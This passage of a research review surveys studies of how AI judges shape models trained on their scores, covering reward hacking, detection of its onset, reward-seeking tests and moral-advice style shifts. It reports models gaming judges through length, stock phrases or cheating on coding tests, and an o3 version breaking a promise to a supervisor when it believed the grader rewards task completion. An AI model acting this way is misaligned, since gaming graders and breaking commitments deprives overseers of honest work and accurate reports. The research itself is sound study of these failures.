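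The researchers trained the policy on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical conversations). On each, they planted one of four biases at a time: toward particular words, a blessing or reassuring tone, self-praise, or a fixed layout. They defined the start of hacking as the first step at which the total score had diverged from the clean score and the favored feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. Since any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of cutoffs and used the most frequent result.

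| Tasks | Planted bias | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |

The odds ratio measures how the feature was associated with real success during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. It divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally likely in both, and a lower ratio means it is less likely in successful answers. In the table, features with low ratios took hold late. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature early if it tends to appear in good work, while the reward for a feature that appears in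 bad work must outweigh the lower clean scores.

This would be a problem for approved examples, which developers choose because they combine a certain manner with good judgment. But six runs are few, and the researchers' follow-up weakens the evidence for the pattern. They reran two of the biases with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both sizes, the layout bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word bias on HealthBench, yet hacking of the layout bias began about 190 steps later. The tasks and the biases both differ between these runs, so something other than the odds ratio may explain the delay.

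How easily the model can produce a feature may partly determine how readily that feature becomes a habit. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B complied at least 95% of the time for words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% for layout. The layout habit also grew slowly once it had started.

Two of the eight settings, tone on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench, produced no hacking. The researchers think the policy rarely wrote reassuring phrases when following instructions, or rigid layouts in medical answers, and might have found these biases with more training. This fits the idea of exposure, since a style the policy almost never produces has almost no effect on training, however strongly the judge favors it.

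The reruns are also relevant to the arithmetic of the tied group. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for words on HealthBench, but only from step 316 to step 262 for layout on VerInstruct. The size of the bonus clearly matters when the clean scores vary, though less than one might expect when it more than triples. Once the layout habit had reached 20% of answers, it took about 140 more steps to reach 30%, regardless of the bonus size.

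Of these cases, the tone bias on HealthBench most resembles a stock moral caveat, because the policy learned to end its medical answers with polite or reassuring remarks. The policy also learned this bias the fastest. Training without a planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the tone bias erased nearly all of that gain, leaving the score at 43.2. The loss didn't show up in a general test in which another AI judge compares answers in pairs. With the tone bias, the policy scored 10.7 on that test, up from 10.3 before training.

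CHERRL uses no approved examples, and its bonus is large, equal to half the range of the clean score. The experiment shows what happens when a judge has a definite taste, but not how often real judges have tastes this strong.

### Finding the onset in training logs

Developers of an ordinary model have no clean score to compare against. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore built an agent, a language model with tools, that looks for when hacking begins using records any developer would have: the training step, the prompt, the answer, the judge's score and the rubric. The agent reads answers from early and late in training, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears at different steps, and narrows down when it starts to become more common.

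With Qwen3.5-plus as its model, the agent found hacking in all six runs and missed the reference onsets by 120 steps in total. More than two thirds of that error came from the slow-growing layout habit. General coding agents given the same records missed by 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning at fixed intervals, raised no alarm in three of the runs. Each search by the agent cost about five cents.

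The agent was better at identifying when a change began than what caused it. On the tone run, it placed the start of the problem within seven steps but described the problem as padding with commentary. All six runs contained hacking, so the test can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. False alarms would be a serious concern for moral answers, because a policy that learns a kinder manner for good reasons will also use some phrases more and more often.

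### Does the policy want approval?

The arithmetic of training can give a policy such a habit even if the policy isn't trying to please its judge and has no idea that a judge exists. The policy can come to write "this is a hard position to be in" much as a person picks up a verbal tic that others have rewarded with smiles.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader (whatever scores its outputs) and adapts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. A model can hack its reward without being reward-seeking. Their example is a model that has learned to always skip difficult software tests without ever reasoning about how it is scored.

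The two explanations predict different behavior if the model comes to believe that its judge now prefers blunt answers. A model acting out of habit would keep opening with sympathy, while a reward-seeking one would become blunt.

The researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI built their test on this difference. They fine-tuned a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what its grader rewards and what someone else wants. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. For a second copy, they swapped the preferences. The gap between the two copies' behavior shows which side has more influence. The conflict is necessary because a model told only the grader's preference might assume that users share it and follow it for their sake.

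The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and reports results on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, whether the opposing side was users, leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little.

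The model's honesty also came to depend on what it believed the grader rewards. In one task, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the model breaking its promise less often once it believed the grader rewards honesty.

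Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding choice, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so training in a narrow exploit seems to have made at least the first model more broadly responsive to the grader.

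This is strong evidence that training can make a model side with its grader, but it comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. The rise was smaller and less certain on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, and there the researchers measured the style of the code, not the moral answer. The documents also stated the grader's preferences outright, whereas a model trained on moral advice would have to infer its judge's preferences from scores or from other training text about AI judges.

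Habit is the simpler explanation for why a model copies approved phrasing, and the better default assumption for a small model trained on one narrow task. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. If so, a large commercial model trained with many different graders could both copy from habit and have some ability to anticipate what a judge rewards.

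The remedy depends on whether the model has formed a habit or is seeking reward. A habit should weaken once training includes cases in which the stock reply fails, such as the drunk nurse, provided the judge notices the failure. Højmark and colleagues warn that broader training may not work on a reward-seeking model, because a model that correctly predicts its grader's verdicts scores as well as one that follows its developers' intent. Such a model could send the nurse straight to her superior when it expected a strict judge and return to the approved style when it expected a lenient one.

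## Are judges given examples easier to game than judges given rules?

CHERRL built its judge's preferences in by hand. A judge given approved answers could pick up preferences from those answers, whereas a list of rules contains no sample answers to imitate. This is a reason to expect examples to make a judge easier to game. The one direct comparison found that they did when the judge used the same few examples for every prompt. When each prompt had its own examples, the result reversed in one of the two settings.

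Rules don't prevent gaming either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions against a rubric-based judge. The policy's score from a reference judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had established the same pattern for learned reward models.

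### Judges that reward likeness to an expert

For years, robotics researchers have trained agents by rewarding them for resembling examples. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a human expert demonstrates a task, such as lifting a red block. A network called the discriminator is given camera images of both the expert's and the agent's attempts, and estimates the probability D that each image came from the expert. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D), which is 0.7 when the discriminator is undecided (D = 0.5) and 2.3 when it is 90% sure the image is the expert's. The agent and discriminator train together, so as the agent improves, the discriminator has to rely on whatever differences remain.

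At first, the discriminator can distinguish the agent's attempts from the examples by whether the block is in the air. Once the agent learns to lift the block too, the discriminator has to rely on irrelevant differences, such as the brightness of the image, and the reward no longer measures success at the task.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, demonstrated this with simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one experiment, they added two blocks irrelevant to the task. The discriminator memorized where the blocks started in the 100 demonstrations and used this to identify the expert perfectly. The best score of a strengthened version of the standard method dropped from about 165 to about 30 out of 200. The agent did much better when its training episodes started with the blocks where they had been in the demonstrations,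 which confirmed that the discriminator had been relying on the blocks' positions. Changing the color of the gripper between the demonstrations and the agent's attempts also hurt performance.

To address this, the researchers showed the discriminator images that differ only in irrelevant ways. They used the first ten frames of each episode, before either the human expert or the agent had done anything useful. Whenever the discriminator could tell the expert's frames from the agent's, training pushed it to unlearn the features it was using. With this change, the agent scored about 180 despite the extra blocks. The researchers didn't have to list the irrelevant features, but they did have to find images that contained no relevant ones.

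An AI judge given five approved answers could go wrong in a similar way once most of the policy's answers give equally sound advice and differ mainly in style. But the judge has less reason to rely on irrelevant details, because developers ask it how good an answer is, while a discriminator is trained only to detect who produced something. The consequences also differ, because a robot can't choose where the blocks start and so learns nothing from a reward based on their positions, whereas a language model can write any phrase its judge favors and would learn to do so.

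*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models. It warns that a discriminator working on raw text can focus on verbosity, word choice or formatting. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, only for producing bug fixes that resembled those of human programmers. The model learned to make small edits, as the programmers did, but got no better at fixing the bugs. The researchers attribute this to the size of an edit being visible in a demonstration, while its correctness is only implicit. The moral judgment in an approved answer is similarly implicit, while its sympathetic opening is visible.

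The same study also contains the best case for rewarding likeness to good examples. When the researchers set the discriminator's score to zero for code that failed its tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. They then tried a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker. Training on the checker alone led the model to exploit the flaw, but adding the reward for likeness raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with little reward hacking. So rewarding likeness can protect against gaming when something else checks the substance. For moral advice, that check would probably have to be another judge.

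### Choosing the features that count

Another option is to decide in advance which similarities to the examples can earn a reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) reduces every answer to eight numbers before the discriminator receives it. Two are another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five are the shares of the text devoted to five topics, and the last is length. The method, PARED, learns which combinations of these numbers indicate an expert's answer. The experts were language models, although the title refers to humans. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children, and the policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

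This choice limits what the policy can gain by copying. Repeating GPT-5.1's usual opening earns no reward unless it happens to raise the helpfulness score, because none of the eight numbers measures openings directly. The same limit applies to good behavior. If the expert answers differently when a nurse seems drunk, the policy can learn to do so only to the extent that it affects the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

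The policy exploited length, a surface feature. The researchers first trained it to imitate the expert answers, then trained it against a discriminator that they had fitted once and left unchanged. The policy's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, while the expert answers averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator rated an expert answer above one of the policy's less than 8% of the time. It had learned that expert answers tend to be longer and kept rewarding length far beyond what any expert had written. Similarly, a judge that has learned that approved answers express sympathy might prefer an answer that expresses it three times. Gaming such a judge would produce answers that exaggerate features of the examples, and a test that looks only for close copies could miss them.

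Refitting the discriminator on the policy's recent answers kept the average answer near 648 tokens. With refitting, the policy beat its original version in 85.8% of the comparisons that another AI judge decided consistently, compared with 58.1% without it. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, giving 84.6% with refitting and 83.7% without. An AI judge with a fixed set of examples in its prompt is more like the discriminator without refitting, because its prompt doesn't change when the policy starts to overdo a feature.

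### Five graded examples against a rubric

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It covers tasks where an expert can grade answers well but can't grade the many thousands that training requires. A strong language model played the expert, and a weaker judge, based on the same model as the policy, supplied the training scores. One policy wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. The other read an AI alignment research proposal and planned the best first experiment.

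Training directly on the expert's scores raised the quality of the stories by 39 points out of 100. Success is measured as the share of this gain that a policy achieves, so a policy that scores 35% has improved the stories by about 14 points.

| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and judge | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Gain from training on the expert's scores | 39 points | 18 points |
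| *Share of that gain recovered with:* | | |
| General grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| One rubric for all prompts | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Five examples for all prompts | largely ineffective | largely ineffective |
| A rubric for each prompt | minimal | no improvement |
| Examples for each prompt | about 35% | no improvement |

To make a rubric, the expert model read ten of the policy's answers, along with its own and the weak judge's assessments of each, and wrote detailed grading instructions. The judge given examples instead saw five answers in its prompt, each with the expert's full critique and score. In both cases, Ye and Benton generated many versions of the prompt, kept the three that brought the judge's scores closest to the expert's, and averaged the scores from those three. They trained the policy 50 steps at a time and used 100 fresh expert grades to check whether its true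 quality had begun to fall.

Some of the judges prompted with examples agreed well with the expert at the start, but the policies over-optimized against them sooner than against the judges prompted with rubrics. That is, the judge's score kept rising while the expert's fell. Replacing the examples with newly graded answers from the later policy did little to restore the agreement. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that, in mathematics, a judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted whether a policy would exploit it.

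This is evidence that examples make a judge easier to game, but the comparison was uneven. The rubrics were based on ten graded answers, while the prompts with examples used only five. Also, a much stronger model wrote the rubrics after studying the weak judge's mistakes, so part of their advantage may come from that analysis and would disappear if the weak judge had to write its own rules. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the general instructions. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they report that results varied considerably between runs that differed only in random seed.

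The result for stories changed when each prompt had its own guidance, based on two, four or six graded answers to that prompt. The examples now recovered about 35% of the gap, and the rubrics recovered very little. But in a run with two examples per prompt, the expert's score fell sharply around step 700 because the stories became extremely long and switched languages. Neither kind of guidance helped with research plans.

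Ye and Benton's examples also differ from approved moral answers. They were random samples of the policy's own work, both weak and strong, and each came with the expert's reasons for its score. A collection of approved answers may include only successes, with no explanation of what made them good. Another of Ye and Benton's experiments suggests that the reasons matter. When they fine-tuned the story judge on the expert's scores alone, over-optimization began within 200 steps every time, whereas a judge fine-tuned on the expert's full written assessments was much more robust. A judge given only approved answers might therefore be easier to game than the one in the table. But neither task was moral, and the researchers did not test whether the policies had copied the examples' phrasing. Faster over-optimization could result from style copying or from many other failures.

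### A reference answer to beat

A study of emotional support, *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. The researchers trained a companion chatbot and found that comparing its replies with a good one delayed reward hacking. For the judge in this experiment, they fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, a reward model that gives each reply a single score, on pairs of better and worse replies. When they used its score directly as the reward, the chatbot began to game it after about 3,000 samples by writing longer and longer replies. When the reward was instead the probability that the chatbot's reply was better than a fixed, highly rated reply to the same conversation, gaming began at about 4,000 samples.

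The researchers traced the judge's preference for longer replies to the approved replies it was trained on. They had kept only high-scoring replies as the better half of each pair, and these were usually longer than the rejected ones. Longer replies often were better, but the judge gave length more weight than any other criterion. It had learned a surface feature from approved material, and the policy then exploited it. Ordinary testing didn't reveal the problem, since the judge chose the better reply in 98% of test pairs, compared with 93.3% for another judge that was far more robust in training.

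The delay may have little to do with the content of the reference reply. A reward model of this kind normally calculates a reply's chance of beating the reference from the difference between their scores. Suppose the reference scores 5 and three of the policy's replies score 6, 8 and 10. Their chances of winning are then 73%, 95% and 99%. The reference is the same for every reply to that conversation, so it can't change their order. But it does shrink the gaps between high scores, so going from 8 to 10 gains only four percentage points. If the researchers used the normal method, the comparison reduced the extra reward for extreme length without making the judge any better at recognizing empathy.

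The final system used a language model judge that read both the policy's reply and a reference reply, and reasoned about what the particular user needed. The policy earned a reward of 1 only if its reply was better than the reference, and the references were mediocre, rated 3 out of 5. Training was steadier, with no sudden jumps in the reward. A judge that reads two replies side by side can use the reference in ways a single score doesn't allow, but the researchers had also changed the type of judge, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reference alone.

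### What cases add to safety rules

Those experiments all gave the examples to the judge. Caputo's argument for precedents in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* was mainly about giving them to the model that has to decide. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of that idea for safety. It compared a long code of rules covering twelve categories of harm with a brief instruction to "reflect well on social norms and applicable law" plus illustrative cases.

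They first put the code or the cases in the prompts of three open models. The models complied with fewer harmful requests when given the cases than when given the code in all nine comparisons, which covered plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). But under one jailbreak method, both increased Llama 3 8B's compliance with harmful requests, from 44% with no extra instructions to 72% with the cases and 78% with the code.

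Training on reasoning that used the cases worked better than training on reasoning that used the code. With about 500 training examples, the same model's compliance rate under the same attack fell from 44% to 38% with the code and to 30% with the cases. Reinforcement learning with the cases brought it down to 20%. The model also answered 89.1% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 88.0% before training, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything.

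Jin and colleagues suggest that the long code made models fixate on alarming words, such as "eliminate" in "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?"

The study's reinforcement learning used no judge, so it doesn't show that examples are safe to give one. The reward was −1 for complying with a harmful request, 0 for refusing without reasoning, and 1 for refusing with any reasoning. Every training request was harmful, so a policy could have earned the maximum reward by refusing each time with the same stock paragraph of reasoning. The cases also came with a much shorter set of rules, so some of the improvement may be due to removing the long code.

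### Why the results differ

How much examples help a judge probably depends in part on whether they answer the same prompt as the answer under review. Five graded stories on other topics have little in common with a new story beyond general quality and manner. With several graded attempts at the same prompt, a judge can see what made one better than another. From the approved answer about the late painkiller, a judge can learn how a good reply sounds, but not what to do about a drunk colleague. It could learn both from an approved answer to the second nurse's question. The medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues fits this explanation, since giving the judge a reference answer for each question worked better than giving it nothing to compare against. The results for research plans don't fit, since examples for each prompt brought no improvement. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable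 models may benefit less from explicit guidance, and Haiku was already a fairly good judge with general instructions.

The variety of the examples probably matters too. If every approved answer opens with sympathy, a judge can't tell from the answers alone whether sympathy is the reason for approval. If half of them are blunt, the opening no longer predicts approval, and the judge has to look for something else they share. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer indirect support in *Chasing the Tail*, using a method that turns examples into rules. They gave GPT-4.1 two strong answers to the same prompt and had it write new rubric items describing what distinguished them. They then scored all the candidate answers with the revised rubric and repeated the process with the top two.

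In the health experiment, a policy trained on rubrics written without any example answers won 21.7% of its comparisons with a stronger model. Refining the rubrics with one pair of excellent answers raised this to 26.5%, four such pairs to 31.4%, and four pairs from a more diverse set of models to 34.4%. Better and more diverse answers also reduced over-optimization in longer runs. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the final comparisons, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences. Rules written from examples can also still reward the examples' style. A rubric writer could turn the approved answer to the first nurse into the item "acknowledges that the situation is hard", which the copied answer would pass.

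It also matters whether the judge scores a response on how closely it matches the approved answer or on whether it beats that answer. A perfect copy gets the maximum score under the first method but only ties under the second, and the final Echo-N1 rule would give it no reward. Requiring the policy to beat the approved answer therefore removes the reward for plain copying, but not for exaggeration. The companion chatbot still beat its references by writing at greater length, and the PARED policy similarly came to look more expert than the experts.

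Finally, a judge may learn more from an example if it also learns where the example would be wrong. Besides its empathy judge, the Echo-N1 system had one that judged whether a reply sounded human. Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained one version of this second judge on isolated replies, and it classified about 91% of test cases correctly. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy learned to write natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation. A version that also read the conversation had almost the same accuracy and proved usable. Its training data included dialogues in which the researchers had replaced the user's last message with one from another dialogue, so that the original reply still sounded natural but no longer made sense.

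Developers could do the same with moral examples. They could place the approved painkiller answer under the question about the drunk colleague, mark it as bad and explain why. The same warm opening and balanced paragraph would then appear in one good example and one bad one, and only the facts of the case would explain the difference.

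## What do models learn to say when an AI judge scores moral answers?

Few researchers have trained a model on an AI judge's scores for moral answers and then recorded how its wording changed. The results so far don't show one typical style. An early model added comforting language to its answers, while a recent one stopped hedging and told people what they must do.

### Stock reassurance in Constitutional AI

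Bai and colleagues found that training for too long could make some of their policies too harsh with people who had asked for something harmful. Other overtrained policies put the same reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", into their replies to most hostile prompts. In one example, the user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The policy rejects the idea as false and harmful, then adds that it is normal to wonder, that the user is worthy exactly as they are, and that it is there to listen.

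The verdict and the reason given for it are right, but the comfort is out of place because nothing in the question suggests distress. The paper also includes sample answers from a policy that the researchers present as a success, and these show a milder version of the habit. That policy wrote "I'm here to support you" to someone whose husband hits them, to someone planning to steal groceries and to someone who asked whether Asians can be trusted. Its advice did follow the facts, giving the first user domestic abuse hotlines and the second assistance programs.

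None of the worked examples in the paper contains the reassuring phrase, so the principles are a more likely source. One principle, used to guide revisions in the supervised stage, was to write what a "thoughtful, empathetic, caring, sensitive friend or therapist" would say.

Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles so that the feedback model would avoid answers that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". They also found that choosing a principle at random for each comparison made the preference model more robust than using one principle throughout.

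The third remedy was to make the labels less extreme. A preference model usually learns scores whose difference matches the labeled probability that one answer is better. A label of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between the two scores, 80% to a gap of 1.4, and 60% to a gap of 0.4. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100%, and the policies learned to give more extreme answers. The researchers therefore moved every label into the range from 40 to 60%. This shrinks a gap of 4.6 to less than a tenth of its size, so the KL penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel much of this effect.)

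These remedies seemed to make the answers better and more varied, but Bai and colleagues describe the improvement only qualitatively and report no count of the stock phrases before and after.

### A tournament of moral arguments

In a recent experiment at Google DeepMind, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) measured the change in wording far more closely. *Consistency Is Not Validity* describes how they rewarded a small model for the quality of its moral arguments, with the model acting as its own judge. They hoped that learning to argue well would also teach the model to judge well, but they saw a risk that training would select for how arguments sound.

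The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, found 185 conflicts between two duties and translated each into logical statements. A logic solver then checked whether a person could fulfill either duty but not both, and 156 passed. Without this check, the policy might have earned rewards by proposing easy compromises. But the solver can't determine which duty matters more, so only the judge could favor one resolution over another.

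The policy was a version of Gemma-4 with about 4 billion effective parameters. Its instructions told it to argue each dilemma from one of five ethical frameworks:

- Kantian ethics, which is based on duties that bind everyone;
- utilitarianism, which aims for the best overall consequences;
- virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do;
- care ethics, which stresses responsibilities within relationships;
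- social contract theory, which looks for rules that people could agree to.

This made 780 prompts, and training went through them twice.

For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers and judged all 28 pairs. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the pair counted as a tie if it preferred a different answer the second time. The judge's instructions listed 15 criteria, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the argument rebuts likely objections, but only the judge's overall preference affected the reward. The instructions included no approved answers and told the judge not to be influenced by length or writing style beyond what the criteria required.

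The researchers converted the wins, losses and ties into a strength, s, for each answer, using this model:

probability that answer i beats answer j = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ))

The number ν is greater than 1, which leaves room for ties. If ν were 1.5, for example, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. They then subtracted a length penalty:

reward = strength − 0.30 × (length − group average) / standard deviation of lengths

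An answer one standard deviation longer than the group's average loses 0.3 from its reward. RLOO then turns the rewards into advantages without dividing by their spread.

Within each group, the length penalty offset the judge's preference for longer answers, leaving almost no relationship between length and advantage. The average answer still grew from 780 words to 1,078 during training. The penalty cancels out when all eight answers in a group grow together, just as the bonus for a caveat does once every answer includes one.

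### The shift to "must" and "should"

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tracked the policy's style by measuring 101 features of its answers, including layout, sentence structure, connecting words and expressions of certainty. For each prompt, they compared the answers from the second time it appeared in training with those from the first. This comparison probably understates the total change, because the policy had already changed somewhat before many of the prompts first appeared.

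The policy's answers increasingly read like verdicts. Its sentences became shorter, and it replaced headings and numbered lists with bullet points and bold type. It used fewer words that introduce reasons, such as "because", and fewer that introduce concessions, such as "although" and "even if". In an early Kantian answer about execution, the policy wrote that a human being has dignity "because it is a rational agent". In a later answer to the same dilemma, it wrote that "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus".

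"Must" and "should" became more common under every framework, and the increase ranged from 24% in Kantian answers to 49% in care ethics answers. Much of the increase came from answers getting longer. Overall, use of these words rose by about one standard deviation, but by only about a quarter of one after adjusting for length.

Training changed 86% of the features in the same direction under all five frameworks, although the frameworks give quite different reasons for acting. In Kantian answers, specifically Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand, while "must" and "should" became more common. The policy had learned a general way of sounding decided, which it could use for any moral theory it was told to defend.

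The researchers also checked whether the judge had rewarded the features that spread. For each feature, they measured how much more reward an answer earned if it had more of that feature than the others in its group. Across features, the correlation between this extra reward and the change in the policy's use of the feature was 0.61. The use of "must" and "should" had the strongest link with reward. Bullet points were one exception, because they spread even though the judge slightly disfavored them.

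This is good evidence that the judge's preferences shaped the style, but it doesn't show that the judge rewarded the word "must" itself. Answers with more of these words may also have given clearer recommendations, which the policy's instructions asked for. On the policy's own answers, the judge's overall preference correlated most strongly with its rating for reasonableness (0.94) and least with its rating for rhetoric (0.53), so the ratings don't suggest that it simply favored eloquence.

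The judge was also tested against people's preferences on pairs of human-written arguments. When it gave the same verdict in both orders, it chose the argument people preferred 78.5% of the time, close to the 80.4% of the much larger Gemma-4 31B. This rose to 93.3% where people's preference was strongest. Developers might reasonably have trusted such a judge, yet it still pushed the policy toward one style. However, people never rated the policy's arguments, and they might have agreed that the later ones were better.

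### More consistent, but not better at judging

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the policy on three sets of moral questions that it hadn't trained on.

MoralChoice offers two actions in each scenario. The researchers reversed the order of the options to see whether the verdict changed.

The second set came from ELEPHANT, a test of excessive agreement with users that Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Social Sycophancy*. It uses posts from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied. One measure, moral sycophancy, is how often a model sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent moral judgments. It is an imperfect sign, since in some quarrels neither side has done anything wrong.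 Another measure is how often a model accepts the user's framing. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a longboarder who has had bad falls and nearly been hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A model accepts the framing if it offers tips and challenges it if it calls the fear healthy.

In the third set, *MORABLES* (2025), a model chooses the moral of a fable from several options, with wrong answers designed to catch shallow reading.

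The researchers also tried an alternative to training that takes much less compute. They put four demonstrations in the starting model's prompt, either chosen to show the desired behavior or picked at random from similar questions.

| | Starting model | After training | Four chosen demonstrations | Four random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reordered (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
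| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Sides with both parties | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Finds the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

Training more than halved the rate at which reordering changed the verdict, and it made the advice much more direct. The policy also recognized ambiguity slightly more often (19.1% of cases, up from 16.0%), so it hadn't become consistent by ignoring moral conflict. But it sided with both parties about as often as before, accepted the user's framing more often, and did worse on the fables.

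Cheng and colleagues classify indirect language as linguistic expression, and taking the user's side or accepting the user's framing as content. In the DeepMind experiment, the measure of expression changed by 19 points, while the two measures of content stayed flat or got slightly worse.

Consistency under reordering is only one part of moral substance, and the model's gain in consistency didn't extend to its other role, judging pairs of human-written arguments. There, reordering changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before.

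The framing result is the least certain of these. The models scored their own answers on this measure, so the researchers had Gemma-4 31B score the same answers again. Its scores also rose, but from 54.3% to 58.6%, and they agreed poorly with the models' own scores on individual answers. The direction of change is therefore more reliable than the level. *FIGS* (2026) also found that ELEPHANT's framing score is high for correct replies delivered in varying styles, so accepting a framing isn't always a fault. The fable result doesn't depend on a judge, but it compares each answer with a single reference moral, and choosing the moral of a fable is quite different from giving advice.

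De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will learn to reach them, and that the easiest premise to base them on is the one the user supplies. For example, if a nurse describes her colleague as exhausted but also mentions slurred speech and a smell of alcohol, such a model might give her firm, well-organized advice about exhaustion. The researchers haven't tested this explanation.

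The demonstrations are this study's closest equivalent to approved examples, although the answering model saw them, not the judge. Even random demonstrations made the model more direct and more consistent than training did. Only the chosen ones made it less likely to side with both parties, and both kinds made it accept the user's framing more often. With the chosen demonstrations, the model also called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, up from 5 without them. So almost any examples could change the model's manner, but its judgment improved only with the chosen ones, which also made other problems worse. The 29.0% and 81.4% are rough because the starting model scored the framing of these answers itself and the larger judge didn't rescore them.

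### What the style depended on

Two further training runs tested what had produced the style. The first replaced the dilemmas from novels with ones a language model had invented. Of the features that had shifted in the main run, 69% shifted again, nearly as strongly. The tone should have faded if the policy had picked it up from nineteenth-century fiction, so this result points to the reward as the source.

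The policy wrote private reasoning before each answer. In the main run, the researchers applied the reward only to the words of the visible answer. The average reasoning shrank from 392 words to 265 as the answers grew, and the two came to share less vocabulary. This makes the visible argument weaker evidence of how the policy reached its verdict, though it doesn't prove that the stated reasons had diverged from the real ones. In the second run, the researchers applied the reward to the reasoning too. A similar share of features shifted, but the shifts were about 70% as strong as in the main run.

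Both variations kept the improvement in consistency, and their policies sided with both parties 3.7 and 4.6 percentage points more often than the policy in the main run. Applying the reward to the reasoning recovered 2.1 points of the lost accuracy on fables, but the policy accepted the user's framing more often. None of the three versions improved on the starting model's moral judgment by these measures.

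The experiment used only one size of model and ran each version once, so another run might give somewhat different figures. The model being trained also served as the judge, so its preferences could change during training. No run used a separate, fixed judge, so the experiment can't show whether the new style came from rewarding argument quality or from the model judging its own work. The main limitation for this report is that the judge had no approved answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a model will copy the style of approved examples. It does show that an AI judge's preferences can change how a model writes about morality without improving its judgment.

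### Which way the caveats moved

Training to please an AI judge made the model hedge less. In independent scoring by Gemma-4 31B, the share of answers giving indirect advice fell from 11.2% to 0.6%. The policy used "can", "may" and "might" more often under four of the five frameworks, so it hadn't come to treat everything as certain, but it made fewer concessions to the other side.

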